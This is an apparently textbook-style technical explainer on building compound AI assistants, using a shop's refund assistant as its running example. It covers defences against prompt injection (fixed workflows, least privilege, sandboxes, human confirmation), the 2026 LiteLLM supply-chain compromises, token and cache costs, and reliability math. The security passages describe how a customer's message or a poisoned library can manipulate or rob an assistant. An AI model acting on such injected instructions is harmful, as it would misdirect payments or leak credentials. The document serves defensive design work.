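CaMeL assumes that the user is honest but that documents may contain malicious instructions. In the shop, however, the customer who writes the request may also be the attacker. A fixed workflow handles this well because no message can add a step. The model that reads the complaint can be limited to returning a few fields, with no access to tools.

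### Limits on outgoing data, sandboxes and confirmation

A company can also restrict where information goes. The software might send email only to addresses already on file, connect only to approved websites, and remove links and images from the model's replies. These limits work even when the model follows a false instruction. They suit a refund assistant, which needs to write to one customer, but are a poor fit for a research assistant, which has to visit sites nobody listed beforehand. Information can also leak through approved sites that let anyone post or upload material.

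A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. It is most useful for agents that run code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that in the company's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts from Claude Code, its coding agent, by 84%, because developers had to approve only actions that crossed the sandbox's boundary. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. A sandbox must limit both file and network access, since an agent with an open network could send out any file it can read, and one with free access to files might find a way past the network limits.

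Sandboxes make some work harder, such as installing software from a site that isn't on the list. They also don't prevent harmful use of a permitted tool. If the shop lets its sandboxed assistant issue refunds, it can still issue a wrong one.

For actions that are hard to undo, the last defence is to ask a person to confirm them first. This helps only if the person sees the actual payee and amount, because a manipulated model's summary may be wrong. Confirmation also takes time on every request, and people who approve hundreds of routine actions soon stop reading them, so the shop should require it only for large or unusual refunds.

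### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

None of these defences helps if the software that connects the parts is malicious. Compound systems use a great deal of other people's software. The projects that Cesarano and Monperrus examined list 4,664 direct dependencies, and those require thousands of further packages, so a developer may never have heard of most of the code that runs.

LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets programs call more than 100 models. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where developers download Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code looked for database passwords, keys to cloud services and remote machines, and the contents of environment variables, the settings where programs often keep their credentials. It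 sent what it found to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own.

According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the attackers got in through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's automated build system ran to scan software for weaknesses. The build system didn't specify a known version of Trivy, so it installed one that attackers had already compromised. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so Trivy could read them even though it didn't need them. The attackers used these credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process.

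LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 malicious downloads. The longer figure is almost certainly right. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, so 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 installs across all versions. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes there would be about 258,000, and the malicious downloads would make up 46% of them, which matches PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installs fetch the latest version. The malware might have gone unnoticed for longer, but according to the security company Integrity360, a fault in it crashed a research firm's machine and led to its discovery.

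Anyone who installed LiteLLM during those hours without specifying a version may have received the malicious code, including people who installed another program that depends on LiteLLM. Users of LiteLLM's hosted service were not affected. The official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, specified exact versions of its components, so its users were not affected either.

The number of victims is less certain. CloudSEK (2026), a security company, identified more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 automated build pipelines that may have been exposed. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) has a firmer headline, but includes CloudSEK's caution that it reconstructed the exposure and that the figures need independent verification. At least one company, Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, has confirmed that it was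 affected, telling Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies".

LiteLLM exposed so many credentials because a gateway needs a key for each provider it sends requests to, and companies often run it on machines that also hold cloud and database credentials. Python packages normally run with all the permissions of the program that loads them, so a malicious library can read everything the program can. Agent frameworks and MCP servers also install LiteLLM, which spread the malicious versions to people who had never chosen to use it. Datadog Security Labs advises companies to treat every credential on a machine that installed either malicious version as stolen. Deleting the package is not enough, because the attackers may have copied the keys.

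### The second LiteLLM attack

In October 2026, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to May, when an employee accidentally published a file containing a key to an internal agent platform. The company noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform.

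The platform ran experimental agents that proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. It held an access token belonging to the owner of the company's account on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The attacker took the token and used it to take control of every repository. Releases normally needed approval from a device in the company's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. The agents needed only a token that could propose changes to one repository, which would have given the attacker far less access.

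The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. Less than five hours after the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense. This time the official Docker images were malicious too, so using them, which had protected users in March, did not protect anyone who took the new release.

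Simple precautions would have protected most users from both attacks. A lock file records the exact version and digital fingerprint of every package, so an installation can't silently pick up new code. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", which makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. Administrators removed both sets of malicious packages within hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. However, a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes an exception for them.

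### Least privilege for the refund

The shop can now set limits on each part of its assistant. In the simplified workflow described earlier, ordinary code fetches the order and issues the refund, so no model needs access to the payment tool.

| Part | What it can reach | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the message | The customer's message | No tools; returns the type of problem and a short description |
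| Order lookup | One order | Read-only; the order number comes from the customer's logged-in session |
| Policy lookup | The refund policy | Read-only |
| Decision | The description, order and policy | Can return only "refund", "refuse" or "send to employee" |
| Payment | The payment service | Refunds only to the original payment method, and never more than the price paid minus earlier refunds |
| Reply | The customer's address on file | No attachments; links only to the shop's own site |

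A clever message could still persuade the model to approve a refund that the customer doesn't deserve. But the most the customer could gain is the price of their own order, refunded to their own card, which they might also get by lying to an employee. If the assistant held an unrestricted payment credential, the same message might get it to send any amount to anyone. Since many people could try the same trick, the shop should also cap the total it refunds automatically each day and have an employee investigate when refunds reach the cap.

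These limits block automatic refunds for some honest customers, such as someone whose card has expired or who received the kettle as a gift. The assistant has to pass these cases to an employee. The shop can count them and loosen a limit if it blocks too many honest customers.

The credentials need the same treatment as the tools. The shop should run its model gateway separately from the code that issues refunds, and give each its own keys. A malicious gateway library could then steal the model keys and read customer messages passing through it, but it couldn't reach the payment service. A spending limit on each model key would cap the bill if a thief used the key. The shop also needs a list of every key and where it is used, so that it can cancel the right ones the same day if there is a leak.

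## Working out the running cost of a task

Because every call resends the growing context, the refund assistant's eight calls process 104,000 input tokens, compared with 6,000 for a single completion. To estimate the bill, the shop needs to know the starting context size, how much each call adds, the number of calls, and how much of the repeated text is billed at a discount.

### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

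Suppose the context starts at *b* tokens and grows by *g* tokens per call over *n* calls. The first call processes *b* tokens, the next *b* + *g*, and the last *b* + *g*(*n* − 1). Adding them up gives

total input = *nb* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2.

For the refund, *b* is 6,000, *g* is 2,000 and *n* is 8, so the total input is 48,000 + 56,000 = 104,000 tokens. Output grows only in proportion to the number of calls, so at 300 tokens per call it totals 8 × 300 = 2,400 tokens.

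Doubling the number of calls doubles *nb* but roughly quadruples the part that comes from growth. Growth contributes more tokens than the starting context once *n* is more than 1 + 2*b*/*g*, which is 7 for the refund. With 16 calls instead of eight, the assistant would process 336,000 input tokens, 3.2 times as many.

The last steps of a long run are therefore the most expensive. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding session whose 261st step processed 166,721 tokens of context to produce 151 tokens of output. The formula assumes the context grows steadily, but software often shortens a long context before it reaches that size.

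### The bill for one refund

At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the single completion costs about $0.02 and the eight calls cost $0.35.

Only 20,000 of the 104,000 input tokens are new: the 6,000 at the start and seven additions of 2,000. An earlier call has already processed the other 84,000. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for those, the bill falls to about $0.12. Several other charges then push it back up:

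| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 20,000 | $3.00 | $0.060 |
| Repeated input | 84,000 | $0.30 | $0.025 |
| Visible output | 2,400 | $15.00 | $0.036 |
| *Subtotal* | | | *$0.121* |
| Fee for storing new input in the cache | 20,000 | $0.75 | $0.015 |
| Hidden reasoning | 1,600 | $15.00 | $0.024 |
| Runs that fail and start again | | | $0.018 |
| **Total** | | | **$0.178** |

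The storage fee is based on Anthropic's 25% surcharge for input cached for five minutes. The reasoning line assumes that hidden tokens make up 40% of all output. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found a share of 41% for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The last line assumes that one run in ten fails and starts again from the beginning, which raises the average number of runs to 1/0.9, or 1.11.

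The table has no line for tool fees because the assistant uses systems that the shop already has. Other agents use paid web searches or rented sandboxes, and those fees can far exceed the cost of the model. Chang and colleagues estimated that rented sandboxes with GPUs (the processors that run AI models) made up more than 99% of the cost of an agent that runs machine-learning experiments. The bill also leaves out the cost of employees who review refunds and repair mistakes.

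The illustrative prices match the list prices of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026. Its successor, Sonnet 5, was a third cheaper by October. The next table repeats the calculation for several models, leaving out storage fees, hidden reasoning and restarts. The Sonnet 5 prices are from October, and the rest come from a list that Zhu and colleagues compiled in June.

| Model | New / cached / output, per million tokens | One call | Eight calls, no cache | Eight calls, with cache |
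|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $0.20 / $10 | 1.5¢ | 23.2¢ | 8.1¢ |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $0.10 / $5 | 0.8¢ | 11.6¢ | 4.0¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 | $5 / $0.50 / $25 | 3.8¢ | 58.0¢ | 20.2¢ |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $0.25 / $15 | 2.0¢ | 29.6¢ | 10.7¢ |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $0.50 / $30 | 3.9¢ | 59.2¢ | 21.4¢ |

Prices differ fivefold between the models, but cached input costs a tenth as much as new input in every row. With a cache, eight calls cost a little over five times as much as one call, whichever model the shop uses.

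The discount also makes some savings smaller than they look. Replacing four of the eight calls with ordinary code, as suggested earlier, cuts the input from 104,000 tokens to 53,000. This reduces the illustrative bill from 34.8 to 17.7 cents without a cache, but only from 12.1 to 8.5 cents with one, because most of the tokens removed were already discounted.

### How a prefix cache works

Before a model writes its output, it processes its whole input in a phase called prefill. Each layer computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. These are lists of numbers that the model uses to find and draw on relevant earlier text when it processes later tokens. The model then writes its output one token at a time, reading all the stored keys and values for each new token.

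A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it. If two calls begin with exactly the same text, the results for that part are the same, and the server can keep them. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used program for running models, does this:

1. After a call, vLLM keeps the keys and values in blocks. It labels each block with a code computed from the text up to that point.
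2. When the next call arrives, vLLM compares its opening text with the stored labels and finds the longest match.
3. It reuses the matching blocks and runs prefill only on the rest.

In the refund's last call, 18,000 tokens come from the cache and 2,000 are new. The cached tokens still take some work, because each new token must be compared with all of them. Chang and colleagues put this work at roughly *U*(*C* + *U*), where *C* is the number of cached tokens and *U* the number of new ones. That is 40 million comparisons, instead of 400 million without a cache.

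The savings are larger in longer sessions. For the chipmaker NVIDIA, Dhanani and Kosec (2026) analysed a 42-call Claude Code session in *Full-Stack Optimizations for Agentic Inference with Dynamo*. The model read 891,000 tokens from the cache and wrote 76,000 to it. If reading costs a tenth of the normal price and writing costs 25% extra, that input costs about 81% less than it would without a cache.

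### What breaks the cache

The match must be exact from the first token, so a change near the top of the context makes everything after it count as new. If the shop's instructions began with the current time, none of the 84,000 repeated tokens would match, and the shop would pay the storage fee on all 104,000. The eight calls would cost about 43 cents, compared with 35 cents without caching. Moving the time to the end of the context would solve the problem.

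Some software changes force the server to process a conversation again in ways that are harder to notice. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), one developer's account of running coding agents on small open-weight models, warns against reformatting old tool results or including details in the opening instructions that change between requests. Side requests, such as asking the model for a conversation title, can also force the server to reprocess the main conversation. In the developer's logs, 44 of 65 side requests reused nothing from the cache.

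Short contexts may not be cached reliably. *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026) measured one provider's cache and found that an opening of about 2,000 tokens was reused in only 53% of the next five calls. Openings of about 4,000 tokens or more were reused every time. The refund's 6,000 tokens would have been long enough.

Caches also expire. Chang and colleagues studied 35,037 sessions with a coding agent whose cache lasted five minutes. Most pauses in the work lasted between one and ten minutes, and about 59% of sessions lost their cache at least once. Rebuilding it accounted for 31.5% of the estimated cost. Zhu and colleagues, who logged their own team's use of Claude Code and Codex, found that misses began after gaps of five minutes and that almost every step missed after an hour. They estimated that keeping the cache through every human pause would have saved at most 12.8% of the cost.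 The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues counted only losses after a person's pause and subtracted what it would still have cost to read the cached text.

If an employee takes more than five minutes to approve the payment before call 5, the provider has to process 12,000 old tokens again, which adds about four cents to the shop's cost.

Shortening the context also breaks the cache, but it can still save money. Many agents use compaction, in which the model replaces a long history with a summary. In the coding agent that Chang and colleagues studied, a compaction used an average of 176,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, and nearly all compactions shrank the context by more than 70%. At the illustrative prices, with the old context still in the cache, a compaction of that size would pay for itself after about four to nine further calls, depending on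 how much of the shortened context the provider has to store again. Compaction isn't worth doing just before a task ends, and the summary may omit a detail that the agent needs later.

### What Microsoft measured

The most detailed evidence on how these costs arise in office software comes from Microsoft 365. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, analysed more than 121 million model calls from four of its applications, collected between June and August 2026. Their data included token counts, times and model names, but not the text of any request.

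| | Deep Research | Enterprise Assistant | Coding Agent | Enterprise Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 8 days | 8 days | 34 days | 24 hours |
| Model calls | 17.0 million | 217,000 | Not logged | 104 million |
| Sessions | 691,000 | 23,500 | 8,200 | 13.2 million |
| Median calls per session | 13 | 1 | Not logged | 3 |
| Calls made by the application itself | 89% | Unknown | Unknown | 60% |
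| Input tokens reused from the cache | 80% | 51% | 50% | 27% |

About 86% of the calls came from one day of Enterprise Chat, so the total is a poor measure of how much evidence there is on agents. But even Enterprise Chat had moved beyond single completions, averaging about 2.5 model calls per user request. Deep Research, which searches a company's documents and writes up the results, averaged 9.4.

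Deep Research is the best test of the cost formula. Its median context grew from 9,764 tokens on the first call to 41,045 on the 11th and 68,118 on the 30th. This is an average increase of about 2,000 tokens per call, as in the refund example, though growth was faster at the start. The formula therefore gives about 1.2 million input tokens for a 30-call session. However, in 91% of sessions with more than one call, the context shrank at least once, typically to 24% of its previous size. The median for the 30th call also covers only sessions that lasted that long.

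Input made up at least 98% of the tokens in all four applications. Deep Research's cache supplied 80% of its input, so if cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, its input would cost 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of the full price. The refund example reuses a similar share, 81%, with only eight calls. In a steadily growing 30-call session, a perfect cache would reuse about 94% of the input, so Deep Research was probably missing some possible savings.

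Some of the loss may come from moving between machines. Arya and colleagues use "deployment" for one endpoint that serves a model, and a busy model has many. Deep Research reused 89% of the context on average when the next call went to the same deployment, 29% when it went to another deployment of the same model in the region, and 24% when it went to one in another region. Enterprise Assistant, which uses only one model, showed a similar drop, from 65% on the same deployment to 28% on another in the region.

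Moving may not have caused these drops, because the calls that moved may have differed in other ways, such as how long the session had been idle. Moves were also rare in Deep Research, where 2.0% of calls moved within a region and 0.9% moved between regions. If all of those calls had reused 89% of their context, average reuse would have risen by less than two percentage points.

Switching between models may matter more. Deep Research uses heavyweight models for its long-running context and lighter ones for smaller jobs. Cache reuse averaged 92.5% when one heavyweight call directly followed another, but 45.1% when a single lighter call came between them. A session used 4.5 deployments on average, and each deployment may need its own copy of the context. When Arya and colleagues simulated the busiest hour with unlimited memory, 5.4% of calls had to process their whole context if all deployments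 shared a cache, and 20.2% if each kept its own.

### How much memory a session needs

The cache is large because the server stores keys and values for every layer of the model. Microsoft keeps the details of its models confidential, so Arya and colleagues based their estimates on Llama 2 70B, an older public model. It has 80 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

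80 × 8 × 128 × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token.

A context of 68,000 tokens therefore needs about 22 GB. An NVIDIA H100, a common GPU for running models, has 80 GB, so it could hold three such contexts if it didn't also have to hold the model.

At the busiest moment, 11,358 Deep Research sessions were open. Keeping each session's largest context in GPU memory from its first call to its last would have taken 502 TB, roughly the memory of 6,300 H100s. The model would have been working on a session for only 5.6% of the time its context was held. The typical pause between calls was about eight seconds, but gaps between user requests accounted for 93% of the idle time, and the longest lasted almost eight days.

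Most of that memory is easy to recover. In a simulation, clearing a session's cache after an hour of inactivity cut the memory required from 502 to 141 TB, while the share of calls that had to process their whole context rose only from 4.1% to 4.5%. A 15-minute limit cut the memory to 97 TB and raised the share to 5.2%. With a one-minute limit, the share rose to 14.1% because the server was clearing sessions that were still in use.

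When memory is much tighter, compressing old caches helps more than deleting them. Arya and colleagues simulated a server with a tenth of the memory it needed in the busiest hour. Deleting the least recently used sessions made 63% of calls start over, and even perfect knowledge of which sessions would return soonest reduced this to 31%. Compressing old sessions to a quarter of their size reduced it to 14%. They did not measure how long the compressed copies took to restore or whether compression affected agents' answers.

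The memory estimates depend heavily on the stand-in model. Newer designs can need far less memory per token, and Chang and colleagues measured at most 11 GB for a Claude Code session running on DeepSeek-V4. The results on idle time don't depend on the model in this way. Agents aren't the only workload that needs a lot of memory. Keeping every Enterprise Chat session in memory would have taken 9,749 TB, because about 349,000 were open at once.

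### Other production systems

Other production records show the same pattern of long inputs and short outputs:

| System | Median input per call | Median output per call | Input from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group's agent platform | 70,026 | 188 | 98.1% in the median request |
| A service running GLM-5.3 | 50,000–100,000 | 200–500 | Not given |
| Claude Code and Codex, one research team | About 120,000 | 214 | 95.7% of all input |

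The first row comes from *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 11.7 million requests over two weeks. The agents in that study do office work and data analysis as well as programming. The second row comes from *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 2.2 million requests to an open-weight model. The third comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose sample of 43 developers may not be typical.

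The refund example is small by these standards, with contexts of 6,000 to 20,000 tokens, so the dollar figures above would be far too low for a coding agent. Reading cached text also accounts for only about a fifth of the refund's subtotal, compared with 59.5% of the cost of the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied. In those sessions, new input accounted for 29.2% of the cost and output for 11.2%.

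The cost of a typical session is a poor guide to the total bill. The median coding session cost $0.61 at list prices, but the average was $9.70, and one session in a hundred cost $178 or more. On Ant Group's platform, the median session made only two requests, while the largest 5% of sessions made 56% of all requests. A company that multiplied the median cost by the number of sessions would underestimate its spending many times over. It needs the average cost to forecast the bill, and data on the most expensive sessions to see how its spending is distributed.

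The system also repeats the same work for different users. Chang and colleagues examined a day of traffic from an assistant that searches the web before it answers. About 27% of its distinct queries appeared more than once, and these made up 67% of all searches. In a simulation, storing results for ten minutes cut total search time by 19%. The shop could store its refund policy this way, but not its order records, which are private and can change at any moment.

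### Paying for idle hardware

A company that runs its own models pays for GPUs whether or not anyone is using them. On weekday nights, requests on Ant Group's platform fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but the GPUs still drew 80% as much power as in the daytime, so each request used roughly 4.5 times as much energy.

Salesforce reports large savings from no longer paying for idle GPUs. The company replaced GPUs that ran around the clock with a service that starts models when requests arrive and shuts them down afterwards (Prasad, 2026, *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems*). Its agent product typically makes two to four model calls per query, and the service scales each model separately. When traffic rose tenfold, the model that converts text for searching had ten times as much work, the main language model six to seven times, and the database tool two to three times.

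The size of the saving is unclear. The summary gives 30–40%, as does the text for ApexGuru, a code review tool. But the results table lists costs 4.8 to 6.1 times lower across three products, a saving of 79% to 84%. For ApexGuru, the table gives 5.7 times, or 82%. Prasad doesn't explain the difference. The lower range is safer to quote because the text ties it to a specific cause, the end of overnight charges.

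Even that saving depends on how wasteful the old arrangement was. A company that pays a provider by the token has no idle GPUs to give up. Prasad acknowledges that renting by use can cost more than dedicated GPUs for a model that is busy all day. Salesforce therefore keeps its busiest models on dedicated machines and rents the rest by use, a mixture it says cost 15–20% less than either arrangement alone.

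Shutting models down also makes the next user wait. After 15 minutes idle, Salesforce's search model took about 30 seconds to start and its main language model about 150. The language model couldn't start until the search model had finished, so the user waited about 180 seconds. Starting the later models as soon as the first request arrived cut this to about 65 seconds.

### Why agents are slow

Most of an agent's calls have to run one after another, so their delays add up. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, the model took a median of 4.9 seconds per step. Eight such steps would take about 39 seconds, plus the time for tools. The refund assistant should be faster because its contexts are much shorter, but a customer would still notice that it was slower than a single call.

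A faster model shortens only the model's share of the wait. In the coding sessions, tools took about 60% of the response time. Only 4% of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of tool time. In five of the ten applications Chang and colleagues tested, tools and other software took at least as long as the model. The shop should therefore check how long its payment service takes to respond before paying for a faster model.

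Long inputs also delay the start of each answer. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) measured the wait for the first token from a small Llama model and found a median of 0.3 seconds for chat and 11.7 seconds for a coding agent. That 34-fold gap is extreme. Across 40 matched comparisons of a single call, the wait was typically 2.8 times as long for the coding agent as for chat.

### Planning capacity

A company that runs its own models has to know how many sessions will be open at once, because each one takes up memory. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* gives a formula based on Little's law, a standard result about queues:

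*N* = *λ* × *T* × (*Z* + *R*).

Here *N* is the number of open sessions, *λ* is how many start per second, *T* is the number of calls in each, *Z* is the average time spent on tools or waiting for a person between calls, and *R* is the model's average response time. Suppose the shop gets 360 refund requests an hour, or 0.1 a second. If each of the eight calls takes four seconds and is followed by a one-second pause, then *N* = 0.1 × 8 × 5 = 4 sessions.

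If the server slows down and each call takes nine seconds, eight sessions will be open at the same rate of arrivals, and they will need twice as much memory. If the server runs out of memory and deletes caches, it has to reprocess more text, which slows it further. A short burst of traffic can therefore cause a slowdown that outlasts it. Open sessions also accumulate when they wait for people. If every refund waited five minutes for an employee, about 34 sessions would be open, nearly all idle.

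Tests with chat traffic overstate how much extra load servers can handle from agents. When *AgentPerfBench* raised the number of simultaneous requests from 200 to 320, servers typically handled 11% more chat requests per second. With agent traffic, most servers had already reached their limit, and 15 of 66 set-ups handled at least 10% fewer requests per second.

Even recordings of other people's agents can be misleading. Gretz and colleagues prepared four large open-weight models for use, first with public recordings and then with recordings of agents running on the same models. With the second set, the servers could handle only about half as many simultaneous sessions before performance fell, and they reached only about 60% of the throughput. A company that bought hardware based on the public recordings would have bought far too little.

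### Sending each call to the right machine

Ordinary web servers often spread requests evenly across machines. When an agent's calls are spread this way, they often miss the cache. Dhanani and Kosec point out that with ten machines, the second call has about a one in ten chance of reaching the machine that handled the first. The software that distributes calls should therefore send each one, where possible, to the machine that already holds the session's context.

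That preference can concentrate traffic on too few machines. In tests by Gretz and colleagues, every session began with the same long tool descriptions, and the first few machines to process them received most of the traffic while the others sat almost idle. The system was supposed to balance the value of the cache against each machine's workload, but it used rough estimates of the number of tokens. Accurate counts fixed the problem. It had not appeared in tests with the public recordings because their sessions shared no opening text.

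Another approach is to assign each conversation to a machine once. Ding, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Observation, Not Prediction*, process the long opening context on one GPU, move the stored result to another, and keep the conversation there until it ends. They measured how long users waited for the first useful output, which excludes tool calls that nobody reads. The 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of conversations exceeded, was 51% shorter than with a system that reconsidered the assignment at every turn. They used a very small model, so the gain may differ for the large models that most agents use.

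On a small set of GPUs, loading the models can be a bigger problem than losing the cache. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent LLM Workflows on Heterogeneous GPUs*, ran teams of agents that needed several models on a few shared GPUs. Under two existing scheduling systems, requests spent 77% to 86% of their waiting time waiting for a model to become available. Their system looks ahead in the workflow and starts loading the next model while the current step is running. It finished a batch of work up to 37% sooner than existing schedulers.

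A shop that rents its models can't choose the machine or decide what stays in the machine's memory. But it can keep the start of the context identical across calls, use one model for the steps that share a long history, and avoid pauses mid-session. For refunds that need approval, the shop could end the session after the decision and save the result. Once an employee approves the refund, ordinary code can issue it, and a model can write the reply in a new call from a short summary of the case instead of the whole history.

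## Testing and improving reliability

A task with eight steps has eight chances to go wrong. If all *n* steps must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* whatever happens in the others, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*:

| Success rate of each step | Four steps | Eight steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 36% |
| 98% | 92% | 85% | 67% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 82% |

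Each step of the refund could therefore do well when tested separately while the assistant as a whole failed one customer in three. To handle 99% of requests correctly, it would need each of its eight steps to succeed about 99.87% of the time. Removing steps also helps. If reliable code replaces four of the calls, as suggested earlier, and the remaining four each succeed 95% of the time, the overall success rate rises from 66% to 81%.

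### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats errors as independent, but errors at different steps often share a cause. Suppose every step fails on the same 5% of requests, such as messages in a language the model reads badly. The assistant then handles 95% of requests correctly, rather than the 66% the formula gives.

One error can also make the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for a long task, so they only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models made more mistakes when the context already contained their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it. If the refund assistant's accuracy started at 99% and fell by one percentage point per step, it would complete 69% of requests, compared with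 92% at a steady 99%.

Some errors do no harm. The assistant could write a poor summary in call 1 and still decide correctly, because the customer's message stays in the context. A badly worded note in call 6 doesn't change the refund, and call 8 only checks earlier work. If only the other five calls matter, the success rate at 95% per step is 77%.

Finally, a system can notice an error and repair it. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models as support agents for a simulated seller of computer parts. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database listed as "VortexLabs", so a search by brand found nothing. Several models told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and searched by product name instead. If the refund software caught 80% of errors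 and retried each of those steps once, with the same chance of success, a step's success rate would rise from 95% to 98.8%, and the chance that all eight steps succeed would rise to 91%.

The true success rate can therefore be higher or lower than *pⁿ*, and the shop has to measure it on whole requests.

### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Research on how long a task an agent can complete uses the same reasoning. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and measured each task's length by how long it took people. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

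Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. This is what *pⁿ* predicts when longer tasks simply have more steps. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and its success rate on a task of length *t* would be

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀),

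where T₅₀ is its 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise, but warned that the pattern might not hold for other kinds of tasks.

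In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The more flexible Weibull curve has a parameter *k* that equals 1 when the hazard rate is constant and is below 1 when the rate falls over time. Estimates of *k* for AI models clustered around 0.6, and all were significantly below 1.

The difference is small near the 50% horizon but large at the high success rates that businesses need. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 99% horizon is about nine minutes under a constant hazard and 31 seconds under a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right.

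*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that these curves can't establish whether the risk falls during a task at all. If an agent gets through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard task 30% of the time, then with equal numbers of both it succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks safer than the first, even though the hazard is constant within each kind of task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

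Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in an older release of the data, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising hazard could mean that agents accumulate errors, or that the difficulty of tasks grows faster than the time humans need to complete them.

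The constant rate is still a reasonable rough guide for planning near the 50% horizon, but the shop can't use any of these curves to determine whether its assistant will handle 99% of refunds.

### Average success and consistency

An average success rate doesn't show whether a system fails on the same requests every time or on different ones. For example, assistants A and B can both average 80% if A has an 80% chance of succeeding on each request, while B always succeeds on eight requests out of ten and always fails on the other two.

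| | Average success | All four attempts succeed | At least one of four succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80% | 41% | 99.8% |
| Assistant B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The middle column is pass^4, where pass^k is the chance that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. The last column is pass@k, which suits work where someone can pick the best of several attempts, such as writing a program and running its tests. It doesn't suit the shop's refunds, because the shop can't issue a refund several times and keep the best result.

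To estimate pass^k, testers run a task *n* times, count the *c* successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. If the assistant handles the kettle request correctly in six of eight runs, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the average to the fourth power would give 32%, which is too high for so few runs.

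Assistants A and B make the same number of mistakes over many customers, but A might refund one customer and refuse another with an identical claim. B is easier to manage because the shop can learn which requests it fails on and send those to an employee.

Real agents' results are partly correlated across repeated runs. Zhao cites an earlier finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

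### Results on the τ-bench tests

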